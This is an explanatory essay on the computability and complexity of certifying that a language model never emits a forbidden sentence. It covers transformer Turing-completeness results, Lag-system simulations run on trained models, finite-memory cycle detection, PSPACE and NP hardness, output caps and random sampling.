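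None of this shows that misalignment is inevitable, because an agent's outputs can settle on something terrible, or vary endlessly and do no harm. An agent that answers every question with "I don't know" converges, so the preprint is wrong to extend its conclusion to "any LLM AI agent". A programmer can also make any agent's outputs settle by freezing them after an hour, without predicting what they would otherwise have been, so the preprint's conclusion that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason does not follow.

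The 2026 paper also reports an experiment in which language models wrote 1,029 comments in ten ethical debates. Some participants had the job of provoking the others, and the open models changed their opinions more often than the proprietary ones. This may be useful to know about those models, but it isn't evidence for or against a theorem about all agents.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) again applies Rice's theorem, here to any non-trivial alignment property of a "Turing-complete AGI", one that can carry out any computation. It adds that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some systems are safe although a given formal framework can't prove it. One such system is the language model built from the machine whose behaviour set theory can't settle.

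*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal (2026) that also covers networks that always finish. For feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers, checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general algorithm. For Turing-complete architectures, the same check is undecidable. A single pass of a standard language model always finishes, so the undecidability result can apply only if running passes in a loop can simulate a Turing machine.

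## Whether a language model can simulate a machine exactly

The model L(T,x) is an ordinary program that outputs probabilities. This model is enough to show that no certifier can be right about every language model, but a developer can ask for a certifier that only has to be right about every transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models), or only about transformers that someone has trained.

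Restricting the class of models can make certification possible, but enlarging it can't, because a certifier that is right about every model in the larger class is also right about every model in the smaller one. The reduction from the halting problem works for a class if a program can translate any machine T and input x into a prompt and a model from that class that simulates T on x exactly and writes F if T halts. Whether transformers meet this condition depends on the precision of their arithmetic and on the loop that runs them.

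### Transformers with hand-picked parameters

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and updates these lists in a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention takes a weighted average of information from each token and the ones before it, and adds the result to that token's list. The network's parameters, which training normally sets, determine how much weight each token gets.

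Suppose the text contains one record for each step of a Turing machine, like the status sentences of L(T,x). To write the next record, the network needs the machine's current state, which is in the latest record, and the symbol on the square the machine is scanning. That symbol may be in a record from a million steps ago, when the machine last visited the square, and attention has to pick out that record. Some constructions give position i the label 1/i to help with this. The labels of positions 10 and 11 differ by almost 0.01, but those of positions 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 differ by only about 0.000000000001, so longer runs need more digits to distinguish the labels.

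Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, and published a fuller account in 2021. Daley links to the 2019 paper in *The hard problem of hard alignment*. The proof avoids the problem with digits by assuming exact arithmetic on numbers of any length.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) needed much less precision. Their transformer is decoder-only, like those that chatbots use, and it writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text written before the answer. The number of bits for each value grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds only a constant number of bits. They also changed the standard architecture slightly. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one of the changes was strict causal masking, which stops a token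 from attending to itself.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, fixed both the number of parameters and the precision of each. They used the context window as a queue. The network reads the oldest token and writes a new one at the end, and then the oldest token drops out. The Turing machine's tape cycles through this queue, so the window has to be about as long as the stretch of tape the machine uses. If the machine takes t steps on s squares, the transformer writes on the order of t × s tokens.

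That requirement on the window is a problem for the reduction. Without knowing whether T halts, the translation would have to choose a window long enough for all the tape that T uses if it does halt. No algorithm can compute such a length for every machine, for the same reason that none can compute the busy beaver numbers. The constructions of Pérez and of Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this problem because their requirements depend on the length of the text so far, which a program can measure as it runs.

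Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that none of these results proves that transformers are Turing-complete. They say that if the precision or the window grows with the text, the result describes a family of networks, one for each length, whereas a company deploys a single network of fixed size. They compare such a family to Boolean circuits, each of which handles inputs of one length. Any computable yes-no question has a suitable circuit for each length, but that doesn't make any single circuit universal.

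They are right about deployed networks, but their objection doesn't make a certifier possible for idealised transformers. If a program can work out the precision that each length requires, the whole family amounts to a single function from texts to next-token probabilities, with a finite description. That satisfies Cotterell and colleagues' definition of a language model, so no certifier can be right about every transformer of this idealised kind. A developer may fairly reply that hand-picked parameters and growing precision are as artificial as L(T,x).

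### Attention over long texts

Many of these constructions also simplify attention by using hardmax, which Li and Wang describe as common practice in such proofs. Hardmax gives all the weight to the token with the highest score, or splits it equally between tokens that tie for the highest. Real transformers use softmax, which weights each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its score, so every token gets some weight.

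If one token in a text has a score of 5 and all the others have −5, that token gets about 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but about 2% in a text of a million. A fixed network can produce only a limited range of scores, so any single token's weight becomes negligible once the text is long enough.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, turn this dilution into a theorem. Take a fixed transformer with L layers that reads a text of n tokens, and change one token other than the last. The network's output then changes by at most

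C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends only on the network. This bound shrinks towards zero as the text grows. In many tasks, such as arithmetic, changing one symbol changes the answer however long the input is. The theorem implies that no fixed transformer of this kind can do such a task for inputs of every length while keeping a fixed margin between the score of the right token and that of the runner-up. This holds even with exact arithmetic and a chain of thought.

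Fixed precision is even more restrictive. Qiao and colleagues prove that no fixed-precision transformer can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, with or without a margin. They also show that, under certain conditions, training that involves randomness has zero probability of producing a Turing-complete transformer, even if the arithmetic is exact.

These theorems concern a single network with softmax attention, so they are compatible with the earlier constructions. Softmax may need only a little extra precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* constructs transformers whose attention weights need precision that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps or of the context size. In base 2, that double logarithm is about 5 for a billion steps.

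The obstacle also disappears if the network doesn't have to read the whole text at once. Qiao and colleagues prove that agents, which combine fixed-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools in a loop, can simulate any Turing machine. But it is then less clear how much of the computing the network does. As Cui and colleagues point out, a system whose loop can run Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of which network it contains. A convincing test of the network therefore needs a loop that does as little as possible.

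### Reading at the front and writing at the end

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) designed such a loop in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* and tested it on an existing trained model without changing its parameters.

In the usual loop, the network reads the most recent text, and anything older than the context window is lost. In theirs, the network reads a few symbols at the front of the text, the loop appends the network's output to the end, and the window moves one symbol along. If the whole text fits in the window, this is the same as ordinary decoding. Otherwise, the output goes to the far end of the text, although the network was trained to predict the token directly after the window.

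A network in this loop is a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a finite list of rules, each of which assigns an output to a short string of symbols. With rules for pairs of symbols, each iteration goes as follows:

1. Find the rule for the first two symbols of the text.
2. Append its output to the end of the text.
3. Delete the first symbol.

The system halts if it outputs a special halt symbol or if no rule applies.

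If every rule simply outputs the first of the two symbols, the text goes round in a circle. ABCD becomes BCDA, then CDAB, and so on. To simulate a Turing machine, we can store its tape in this circle and mark the symbol under the machine's head, here with an asterisk. Three types of rule move the mark one place to the left:

- If neither symbol has the mark, output the first symbol.
- If the second symbol has the mark, output the first symbol with the mark.
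- If the first symbol has the mark, output it without the mark.

Starting from A B C\* D, the text changes like this:

A B C\* D → B C\* D A → C\* D A B\* → D A B\* C

After three iterations, the mark has moved from C to its left neighbour, B. The mark can move left because B and C\* are both in the window when B is at the front, so the output for B can depend on the mark.

Moving the mark to the right is much harder. When D is at the front, the window contains D and A, and C has already gone to the back, so no rule can pass the mark directly from C to D. The mark could instead travel left round the circle until it reached D, but the rules would have to stop it there, and by then nothing in the text would show where it started.

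Schuurmans and colleagues solve this by leaving a stationary marker on C and sending two signals left round the circle. They compare the signals to the minute and second hands of a clock, because the slow one advances one place each time the fast one completes a circuit. When the slow signal reaches D, it and the stationary marker are in the window together. This triggers a third signal, which goes round the circle and fixes the mark on D.

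For a text of n symbols, this manoeuvre takes n(n−1)² + n + 1 iterations. A full step to the right, which also includes updating the machine's state and rotating the text back to its starting position, takes n(n−1)² + 3n iterations, while a full step to the left takes only 2n.

The two-state machine that halts after six steps moves right three times and left three times. On a text of six symbols (five squares of tape and an end marker), each step to the left takes 12 iterations and each step to the right takes 168, so the whole run takes 540.

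### Why some rules must output two symbols

If every rule outputs exactly one symbol, the text never grows, because each iteration deletes one symbol and appends one. The simulated machine can then use only the tape it had at the start. A Turing machine with this restriction is called a linear bounded automaton. With a fixed amount of tape, it must eventually halt or return to an earlier configuration, so the halting problem for these machines is decidable.

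A loop that appended only one symbol at a time therefore could not be used for the reduction, however capable the network was. Cui and colleagues show that fixed transformers in such a loop can compute exactly what linear bounded automata can. A window of two tokens is enough for this, because a transformer's parameters can be set to reproduce any table of outputs for pairs of symbols.

The text grows when the machine's head moves onto the end marker. A rule then replaces the marker with a blank square and a new end marker, which makes the tape one square longer. If the window moved on after the first of these two symbols, the second would depend on the wrong part of the text. Schuurmans and colleagues therefore alter the loop slightly so that the window stays still while the model writes one or two symbols and then a stop token. The loop then discards the stop token and moves the window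 along by one symbol.

With this change, even a very crude language model can simulate any Turing machine. The proof covers 4-gram models, which choose each symbol based only on the three before it. Since such simple models can be universal computers, being one is little evidence that a language model reasons or writes well.

### Checking 2,027 rules

A trained model can't have a new set of parameters for each Turing machine, so Schuurmans and colleagues used a universal machine, which can simulate all the others. They chose U₁₅,₂, one of the smallest known, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods designed with 15 states and two tape symbols. A smaller machine is better because a description of all its rules has to fit in the model's prompt.

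Translating U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system produced 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Only 16 of the rules output two symbols. Each symbol combines the content of a tape square, the machine's state if the head is there, and any signal passing through.

The model was Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. Every call began with the same system prompt, which contained copies of the entire rule set, with each symbol written as a pair of tokens. The two symbols at the front of the text followed this prompt. After some experimentation, the researchers found a system prompt with which the model gave the correct output for all 2,027 rules under greedy decoding with all random seeds fixed.

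If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, this test can show that the system will behave correctly in runs of unlimited length, which a finite test usually can't do. The model never reads more than the system prompt and two symbols, so a correct run of any length contains only prompts that the researchers tested. If every response is the same as in the test, the whole run is exact. Gemini and its loop would then be an example of the universal model U, and no algorithm could determine for every starting text whether the simulated machine halts.

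Schuurmans published an earlier version of this result in 2023, in the other paper that Daley links to. That version gave the model an external memory that it could read and write at any address. Regular-expression parsers, which search text for patterns, passed information between the model and the memory. The 2024 paper acknowledges that these parsers did some of the computing in place of the model. The later loop only stores the text, moves the window and discards the stop token, but it still supplies the unlimited memory that the model lacks.

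Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) had also obtained the result with Gemini-1.5-Pro-002, but they report in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that this model has since been deprecated, so outsiders can no longer check that result. They repeated the work with Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose parameters are public. This time the Lag system had 1,857 rules over 249 symbols, and an automated search found a system prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly.

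The researchers also tested untrained networks with random parameters. These can't follow written instructions, so the researchers left the network unchanged and trained only a codebook, which represents each of the 249 symbols as a list of numbers. With lists of 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that let the network apply all 1,857 rules, across 30 random starting points and three network designs.

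Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes language models easier to program and does not give them their computational power. This seems right, but the codebook is partly responsible for the result. It contains almost 16,000 adjustable numbers, which were trained specifically to satisfy 1,857 rules. The experiment doesn't suggest that an untrained network would simulate anything in normal use.

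### What the check does not establish

The Gemini test shows that the model can look up the right entry in a table in its prompt. In a conversation, a model reads the latest part of the text and has no such table unless a user provides one, so the test is not evidence that it could keep track of a long computation in a conversation.

The test also leaves out the last step of Daley's argument. None of the 2,027 rules outputs a sentence advocating violence, so a programmer would have to add a rule that outputs F when the simulated machine halts. A model trained to decline such requests might apply every other rule correctly and still not write F. It would then be a universal computer that never advocates violence, and a certifier that always answered "never emits" would be right about it. What F says doesn't matter when the class of models includes every program, but it can matter for a single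 trained model, which would probably write F if it were a harmless phrase such as "blue elephant".

Exact simulation also assumes that the same prompt always gives the same output. Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens, but the probabilities may still vary slightly between runs. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. A server that processes many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a difference in the last digits can change which one greedy decoding selects.

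A single round of tests could easily miss errors of this kind. If a model got one rule in a thousand wrong at random, it would still have about a 13% chance of getting all 2,027 rules right.

### How errors accumulate

Small error rates matter because the simulation is so slow. For a text of 100 symbols, moving the head's mark one place to the right takes 100 × 99² + 101 = 980,201 iterations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each iteration goes wrong with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance of completing the move without an error is then

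0.999999^980,201 ≈ 0.38.

The chance of completing ten such moves is about one in 18,000.

A single error can make a machine that should have halted appear to run forever. If the model omits the machine's state when it copies the symbol under the head, and no other symbol carries a signal, the text no longer contains a head. The rules then rotate the text forever, and F never appears.

Much of this fragility comes from the particular construction. In Li and Wang's queue, a step on 100 squares of tape takes on the order of 100 tokens, so with the same error rate it would succeed about 99.99% of the time. Sampling each output three times and taking the majority would also reduce the error rate, from one in a million to about three in a trillion if the errors were independent. The move that had a 0.38 chance of success would then fail only about three times in a million. However, voting can't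 correct a rule that the model gets wrong every time, and it makes the loop do more of the computation.

The theorem requires an error rate of exactly zero. If every iteration has the same positive chance of error, independently of the rest, a run that never ends will contain an error with probability 1. Exact simulation is therefore a property of the mathematical function defined by the parameters, the greedy rule and a fixed order of arithmetic. Anyone with the parameters of an open model can in principle run it this way, but a customer who sends prompts to a company's server can't be sure that the server does.

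### Which models the reduction covers

The reduction applies to any class of models that contains an exact simulator for each Turing machine, as long as a program can find the simulator for a given machine and that simulator can write F. Language models in the formal sense meet these conditions, as do idealised transformers whose precision and context window grow with the text.

A single trained model can also qualify if we count each starting text as a separate case. It needs a loop with unlimited storage, arithmetic that never varies, and a prompt that makes it apply every rule correctly, including the one that outputs F. The Llama result nearly meets these conditions but lacks the rule for F.

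Most deployed models fall outside all of these classes. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, excludes models with a fixed context window and finite precision from her undecidability result because they are not Turing-complete in the strict sense. For those models she relies on the NP-hardness result, under which certification is slow in the worst case but not impossible.

Even within a class that the reduction covers, the theorem doesn't identify which models are hard to certify. A transformer that outputs the end token on every input is easy to certify, although it belongs to the same idealised class as the exact simulators. A developer who wants a certifier that is always right has to define a class that excludes the simulators. Limiting the class to trained models doesn't exclude them, because someone could train a network to follow the 2,027 rules.

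## What changes when memory is finite

A developer can exclude the exact simulators by limiting memory. Suppose a model has a fixed context window, fixed-precision arithmetic that always runs in the same order, and greedy decoding. Its next token depends only on the text in the window, and only finitely many texts fit there. If the same text fills the window a second time, the model chooses the same tokens as it did the first time, so its output repeats forever.

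With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of N tokens, there are V^N full contexts. Once the window is full, a run that continues for V^N more tokens must have repeated a context. For a given prompt, a certifier can run the model until that happens. If the model stops or writes the forbidden sentence F before then, that settles the question. Otherwise, the certifier runs the model for as many further tokens as F contains, in case F straddles the point where the repetition starts. If F still hasn't appeared, it never will.

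The same method works for a category such as advocacy of violence, as long as some algorithm can judge each sentence on its own. Once the output starts to cycle, the model writes no new sentences, so the certifier has only finitely many to judge.

Even when a model's memory is finite, it can be undecidable whether the model will ever break a ban that depends on the whole transcript. Suppose a rule forbids any text that consists of n copies of the description of a Turing machine that halts within n steps on a blank tape. An algorithm can check whether a finished text breaks this rule. But a model that only repeats the description of a machine T will break the rule if and only if T halts on a blank tape. Such a model needs only enough memory for one copy of the description.

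### A model with eight contexts

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are eight full contexts. Suppose that the model writes 0 if the sum of the last three digits is even and 1 if it is odd. After the prompt 001, the window goes through these contexts:

001 → 011 → 110 → 100 → 001

The model has written 1, 0, 0, 1 and will repeat those four digits forever. After the prompt 010 or 101, it alternates between 1 and 0. After 000 it writes only 0s, and after 111 only 1s. If the forbidden string is 111, a certifier can approve every three-digit prompt except 111.

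With a different table of next tokens, the model writes 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 after the prompt 000 and goes through all eight contexts before repeating one. Such a table exists for every V and N, so no bound lower than V^N holds for all models.

In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) describe language models in general as a finite set of states with a probability for each move between them. They trained a small GPT-like network on 40 binary digits that followed a rule about the sum of the previous three, then recorded its probabilities for all 14 possible contexts, including the six with only one or two digits. The network's complete behaviour fits in a 14-by-14 table.

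### A model with 10^640,000 contexts

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000, the number of full contexts is

100,000^128,000 = 10^640,000,

a 1 followed by 640,000 zeros. A window of a million tokens would raise this to 10^5,000,000. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, whose window was far shorter, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible moves between contexts at about 10^9,632.

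Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones by assuming that only about b tokens can sensibly follow any text, which gives on the order of V × b^(N−1). If b were 10, there would still be about 10^128,004 plausible contexts. A certifier can't ignore the implausible ones, because a user can type gibberish and a model can produce it.

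No computer could go through this many contexts. One that had run a billion billion passes every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36 passes. A particular run may repeat a context much sooner, for example if the model gets stuck on one phrase until it fills the window. But if a random table assigned each context its next token, the first repetition would typically come after about 10^320,000 tokens, roughly the square root of the number of contexts.

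### A long wait in a small memory

A certifier can recognise a repetition by storing only two contexts at a time, rather than every context it has seen, if it uses a standard method for detecting cycles. It runs two copies of the model from the same prompt, and the fast copy generates two tokens for each one the slow copy generates. If the output repeats, the fast copy eventually catches up with the slow one inside the loop, and their windows match. By then, the fast copy has been through every context in the run.

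With the prompt 001 in the example above, the slow and fast copies match after four steps. The slow copy goes through 011, 110, 100 and 001, while the fast copy goes through 110, 001, 110 and 001.

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so a full window of 128,000 tokens takes about 272 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The two copies can share the network's parameters and take turns using the working memory needed for a pass. If the software also keeps intermediate results from tokens that have left the window, the certifier has to compare those too, but the total is at most about twice the memory the model uses.

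In their 2024 preprint, Melo and colleagues accept that a real computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M states, so its behaviour is decidable in theory. But they argue that checking it would take "a much bigger computer", that checking the bigger computer would take a bigger one still, and so on without end. This is wrong about the memory needed to check whether a model ever emits F on a given prompt, since twice the memory is enough. They are right that the task is intractable, but the reason is the time it would take.

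Melo and colleagues have a reason to think that the checker must be bigger than the model. Otherwise, a model could contain a copy of its checker, run it on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, as the program D does with H in the proof about halting. This argument shows only that the checker must be too big to fit inside the models it checks. A checker that uses 2m bits of memory to check models with up to m bits is too big to fit, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

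Cycle detection is a short program, and one proof of its correctness covers every memory size. The checker can therefore be trusted without searching through all its states, so there is no need for an endless series of bigger computers, each checking the one before.

### PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory at most polynomial in the length of the input, such as its square, with no limit on time. Cycle detection puts our question in this class. The input is a network, a prompt and a window, and the certifier needs enough memory to hold two contexts and run one pass of the network.

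This assumes that the input's length includes every position in the window. If the input instead gave the window size as a number and the prompt was short, the memory needed could be exponential in the length of the input, because a number such as 128,000 takes only six digits to write.

The question is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, at least for transformers with hardmax attention. Li and Wang prove that constant-size transformers with a window proportional to s can solve exactly the problems that Turing machines can solve with memory proportional to s. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer because it only has to store the tokens in the window and calculate one pass at a time. Their queue construction shows that a transformer can also simulate the Turing machine.

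That construction didn't work as a reduction from the halting problem, because no program can calculate the window it needs for an arbitrary machine. A problem in PSPACE has a polynomial limit on the tape, so a program can calculate a long enough window and then set up the transformer to write F if the answer is yes. A certifier for transformers with finite windows could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, including Sokoban puzzles, one of Li and Wang's examples. Li and Wang don't discuss certification, but their theorem implies that certifying these transformers is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem there. Most theorists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

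*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also reaches a PSPACE-hardness result, through logic. It asserts that specifying alignment requires a very expressive logical language, and that checking statements in this language is PSPACE-hard even for one fixed finite system. Li and Wang's theorem is better evidence here because it applies to something as simple as a ban on one sentence. The paper also concludes that checking a fixed system demands "an impossible combinatorial explosion of memory". That doesn't follow, because even the hardest problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory. Theorists do expect the time needed for the hardest ones to grow faster than any polynomial.

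### Whether any prompt is dangerous

Whether any prompt leads to F is also decidable for a model with a fixed window. Only the last N tokens of a long prompt affect the output, so a certifier can go through every possible context and run cycle detection on each. The certifier needs memory for one more context, to keep track of which prompt comes next. The worst-case time rises to around 10^1,280,000 passes.

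In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study a related question about transformer encoders, which read a whole text of any length at once and return a verdict instead of writing more text, as a spam filter might. They ask whether any text makes a given encoder return 1. Checking a particular text takes one pass, so all the difficulty comes from the number of possible texts.

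This question is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders with exact arithmetic and hardmax attention. The proof is a reduction from a tiling problem. A tiling system is a finite set of tiles with rules about which tiles can be next to each other and which must come first and last. The problem is whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. No algorithm can answer this for every tiling system, because the rows can be made to represent the successive configurations of a Turing machine.

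We can write a triangle of tiles as a text by listing the rows in order. The first row then takes position 1, the second takes positions 2 and 3, and the third takes positions 4 to 6. The tile below position 2 is at position 4, and the tile below position 3 is at position 5. Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder with four layers that checks such a text:

1. The first two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position.
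2. The third layer compares each tile with its neighbours in the text and with the tile below it.
3. The fourth layer combines the results.

The encoder returns 1 if and only if the text is a complete tiling that follows all the rules. An algorithm that could determine whether some text makes an encoder return 1 would therefore solve the tiling problem.

This encoder only checks a Turing machine's run, which the text contains in full, rather than simulating the machine. A question about a network that always finishes after one pass can therefore still be undecidable, if the question covers texts of every length. In Daley's argument, by contrast, the prompt is empty and the model has to carry out the run itself.

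Sälzer and colleagues also examine more realistic restrictions, and their results use the complexity classes NP and NEXPTIME. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NEXPTIME is the corresponding class for exponential time.

| Encoder's arithmetic | Length of text | Does any text make the encoder return 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised | Unlimited | Undecidable |
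| Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Idealised | At most n tokens, with n written as n strokes | NP-complete |
| Idealised | At most n tokens, with n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed width, with position labels that repeat periodically | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed width, with any position labels | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

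Logarithmic precision doesn't help because a logarithmic number of bits can exactly represent the numbers in the tiling construction, which grow only polynomially with the length of the text.

How the limit is written matters because complexity theory measures difficulty relative to the length of the input. A limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 strokes to write in unary but only ten digits in binary. The search is the same either way, but its length is exponential in the number of binary digits.

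Fixed-width arithmetic makes it decidable whether an encoder accepts at least one text, because the encoder can distinguish only a limited number of cases. If it accepts a very long text, we can cut out some stretch and it will still accept the rest. An encoder with periodic position labels that accepts at least one text must therefore accept one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, and an algorithm can check every text up to that length.

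The hardness proofs use hardmax, and Sälzer and colleagues say it is unclear whether similar results hold for softmax. Their encoders also let every token attend to the whole text, whereas masking in a chatbot's network prevents a token from attending to later ones.

Masking can make the question harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies fixed-precision transformers that can use masking and whose attention always picks a single token, the leftmost or rightmost if there is a tie. Deciding whether any text makes such a network accept is EXPSPACE-complete, so an algorithm needs exponential memory in the worst case. A network whose size is polynomial in n can count to 2^(2^n), which is about 10^308 for n = 10. The shortest text that a network accepts can be about that long, so testing it on short texts is a poor guide to its behaviour on long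 ones.

If F is a single token, a network that accepts a text can represent a decoder that writes F next. The result then suggests that certifying decoders with unlimited windows would be very hard even for one token of output. A deployed model has a limited window, so the results for texts of limited length describe it more closely.

### Every memory size at once

A developer who has certified a model for one memory size may want the guarantee to hold on larger machines. The model L(T,x) simulates T on x and writes F if T halts. Suppose a version of it stops without writing F if it needs more than m bits of memory. For any given m, a certifier can decide whether this version ever writes F. But L(T,x) is safe at every m if and only if T runs forever on x, so no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary T and x. A certifier could confirm a violation by trying m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it could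 never confirm safety this way.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* makes the same point with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot about first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. He proved that no algorithm can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, meaning every finite set of objects with particular relations.

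The proof translates a Turing machine into a sentence about a grid of moments and tape squares. The sentence states that the moments come in order, that the tape starts with the right symbols, that each moment follows from the one before according to the machine's rules, and that the machine halts at some moment. A small grid makes this sentence true for the two-state machine that halts after six steps, but no finite grid does for the version that runs forever. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if the machine runs forever. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually confirm every case of a machine running forever, which no algorithm can do.

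The paper uses this theorem against the proposal by Melo and colleagues to build AI systems that always halt, so that their alignment becomes decidable. It accepts that an exhaustive search can check any one finite system, but points out that no algorithm can check a property across all finite hardware configurations. This is correct, but it only matters to a developer who needs a guarantee with no upper limit on memory. If the hardware's memory has a fixed limit, there are only finitely many sizes to check. The paper replies that a system that modifies itself may move to any configuration next. That is a good reason to limit what such a system can acquire, but it doesn't make the question undecidable for a model on a known machine.

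The theorem also does not rule out proofs that a particular model is safe at every memory size. For example, there is a one-line proof for a model that writes "All is well." forever.

A longer prompt can give a model more memory. Cui and colleagues showed that a fixed transformer in a loop that appends one token and deletes one is equivalent to a linear bounded automaton, so its tape is only as long as its prompt. For any one prompt, it is decidable whether the model ever writes F. But a programmer can set up the network to simulate T on x in the prompt's space and write F only if T halts before the space runs out. Assuming that users can't type the special tokens that record the machine's state, some prompt leads to F if and only if T halts on x. Whether any prompt leads to F is therefore undecidable for this kind of system, even though every network in it has a window of two tokens and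 fixed precision.

### Summaries, files and tools

The usual loop discards old text when the window is full, but many products summarise it instead. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have a command that replaces part of the earlier conversation with a summary. Cui and colleagues analyse a loop in which the network writes a summary whenever the window fills up, replaces the summarised text with it, and then reads more of the input.

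They prove that such a system needs only a constant amount of memory, however long its input is. For example, it can't check whether two passages of unlimited length are identical, because there are more possible first passages than possible memory states. This limitation helps a certifier, because with a finite number of states it is decidable whether any prompt leads to F, even if prompts can be any length. The number of states can still grow exponentially with the size of the window.

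Coding assistants can also save text in a file and read it again later, which gives them memory outside the window. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, compared with about 2 million for a window of 128,000 tokens, so the number of possible states rises to about 10^2,400,000,000,000, which is still finite. A model that can read and write external memory has the full power of a Turing machine only if that memory is unlimited. An agent that can rent more storage whenever it runs out comes closer to having unlimited memory, because its memory isn't fixed in advance.

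Tools can break cycle detection, which relies on the model doing the same thing whenever it is in the same state. A clock or a web page may give a different result the second time, so a certifier has to treat each tool result as new input and check whether any sequence of results could lead to F. This is still decidable if the memory is finite and each result has a maximum length, because the certifier can search the finite set of states for a path to F. That search is much larger than following a single run.

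### Length caps

A cap on output tokens makes the question decidable even if memory is unlimited. If a model can write at most 10,000 tokens, a certifier can check a given prompt by running at most 10,000 forward passes, which takes about as much computation as producing the answer.

Theoretical work on chain of thought often uses a similar cap. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines a transformer's answer as the token it writes after a number of steps set only by the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which surveys such results, reports that decoders with suitable step limits have the power of standard complexity classes such as polynomial time, and that decoders with no limit can simulate any Turing machine. It notes that the number of steps must be known in advance in the limited models, whereas the unlimited ones stop when they write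 a special "accept" token.

Checking every prompt is still difficult with a cap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Running the model on a dangerous prompt proves that it is dangerous, so deciding whether one exists is in NP if the prompt and the output both have limits written in unary (as a row of strokes). Proving that none exists may take much more work. The NP-hardness result that Agarwal applies to deployed models describes only the worst case, and some networks are much easier to check.

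A cap must also apply to the whole system. If a user replies "continue", the model's answer becomes part of the next prompt and the count starts again. Similarly, Melo and colleagues note that an agent may never stop even if each call to its language model has a fixed limit, because the program can keep making calls. They suggest a global counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state.

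One proposed example of a tractable limit is 2^80 steps, compared with 2^1,000,000 for a system with a megabit of memory. But at a million passes per second, a certifier would need about 38 billion years to follow a run that long. A cap has to be far lower for anyone to check it by running the model.

With a low cap on tokens, even the model that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is easy to certify. In 10,000 tokens, it can test fewer than 10,000 even numbers, and all of them are sums of two primes, so the capped model never writes F, whether or not the conjecture is true.

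## What changes when tokens are sampled at random

With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one text, so a certifier has only one run to follow. Chatbots usually sample their tokens instead, so one prompt can lead to an enormous number of texts, most of them extremely improbable.

A transformer gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any real number, and turns these scores into probabilities with softmax, as it does in attention. If the scores are z₁ to z_V, token i has the probability

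e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_V)).

If three tokens have scores of 5, 0 and −10, the exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 0.000045, so the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0000003. Programs often first divide the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens likelier, but it doesn't remove the others. The exponential of any number is positive, so in exact arithmetic no token has a probability of 0.

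The probability of a sentence is a product of finitely many positive token probabilities, so it is positive too. A model that samples from softmax can therefore write the forbidden sentence F after any prompt, as long as F fits within the length limit. This proves, without using the halting problem, that "never emits F" is false for every model of this kind. The model L(T,x) is not of this kind, because it gives one token a probability of exactly 1.

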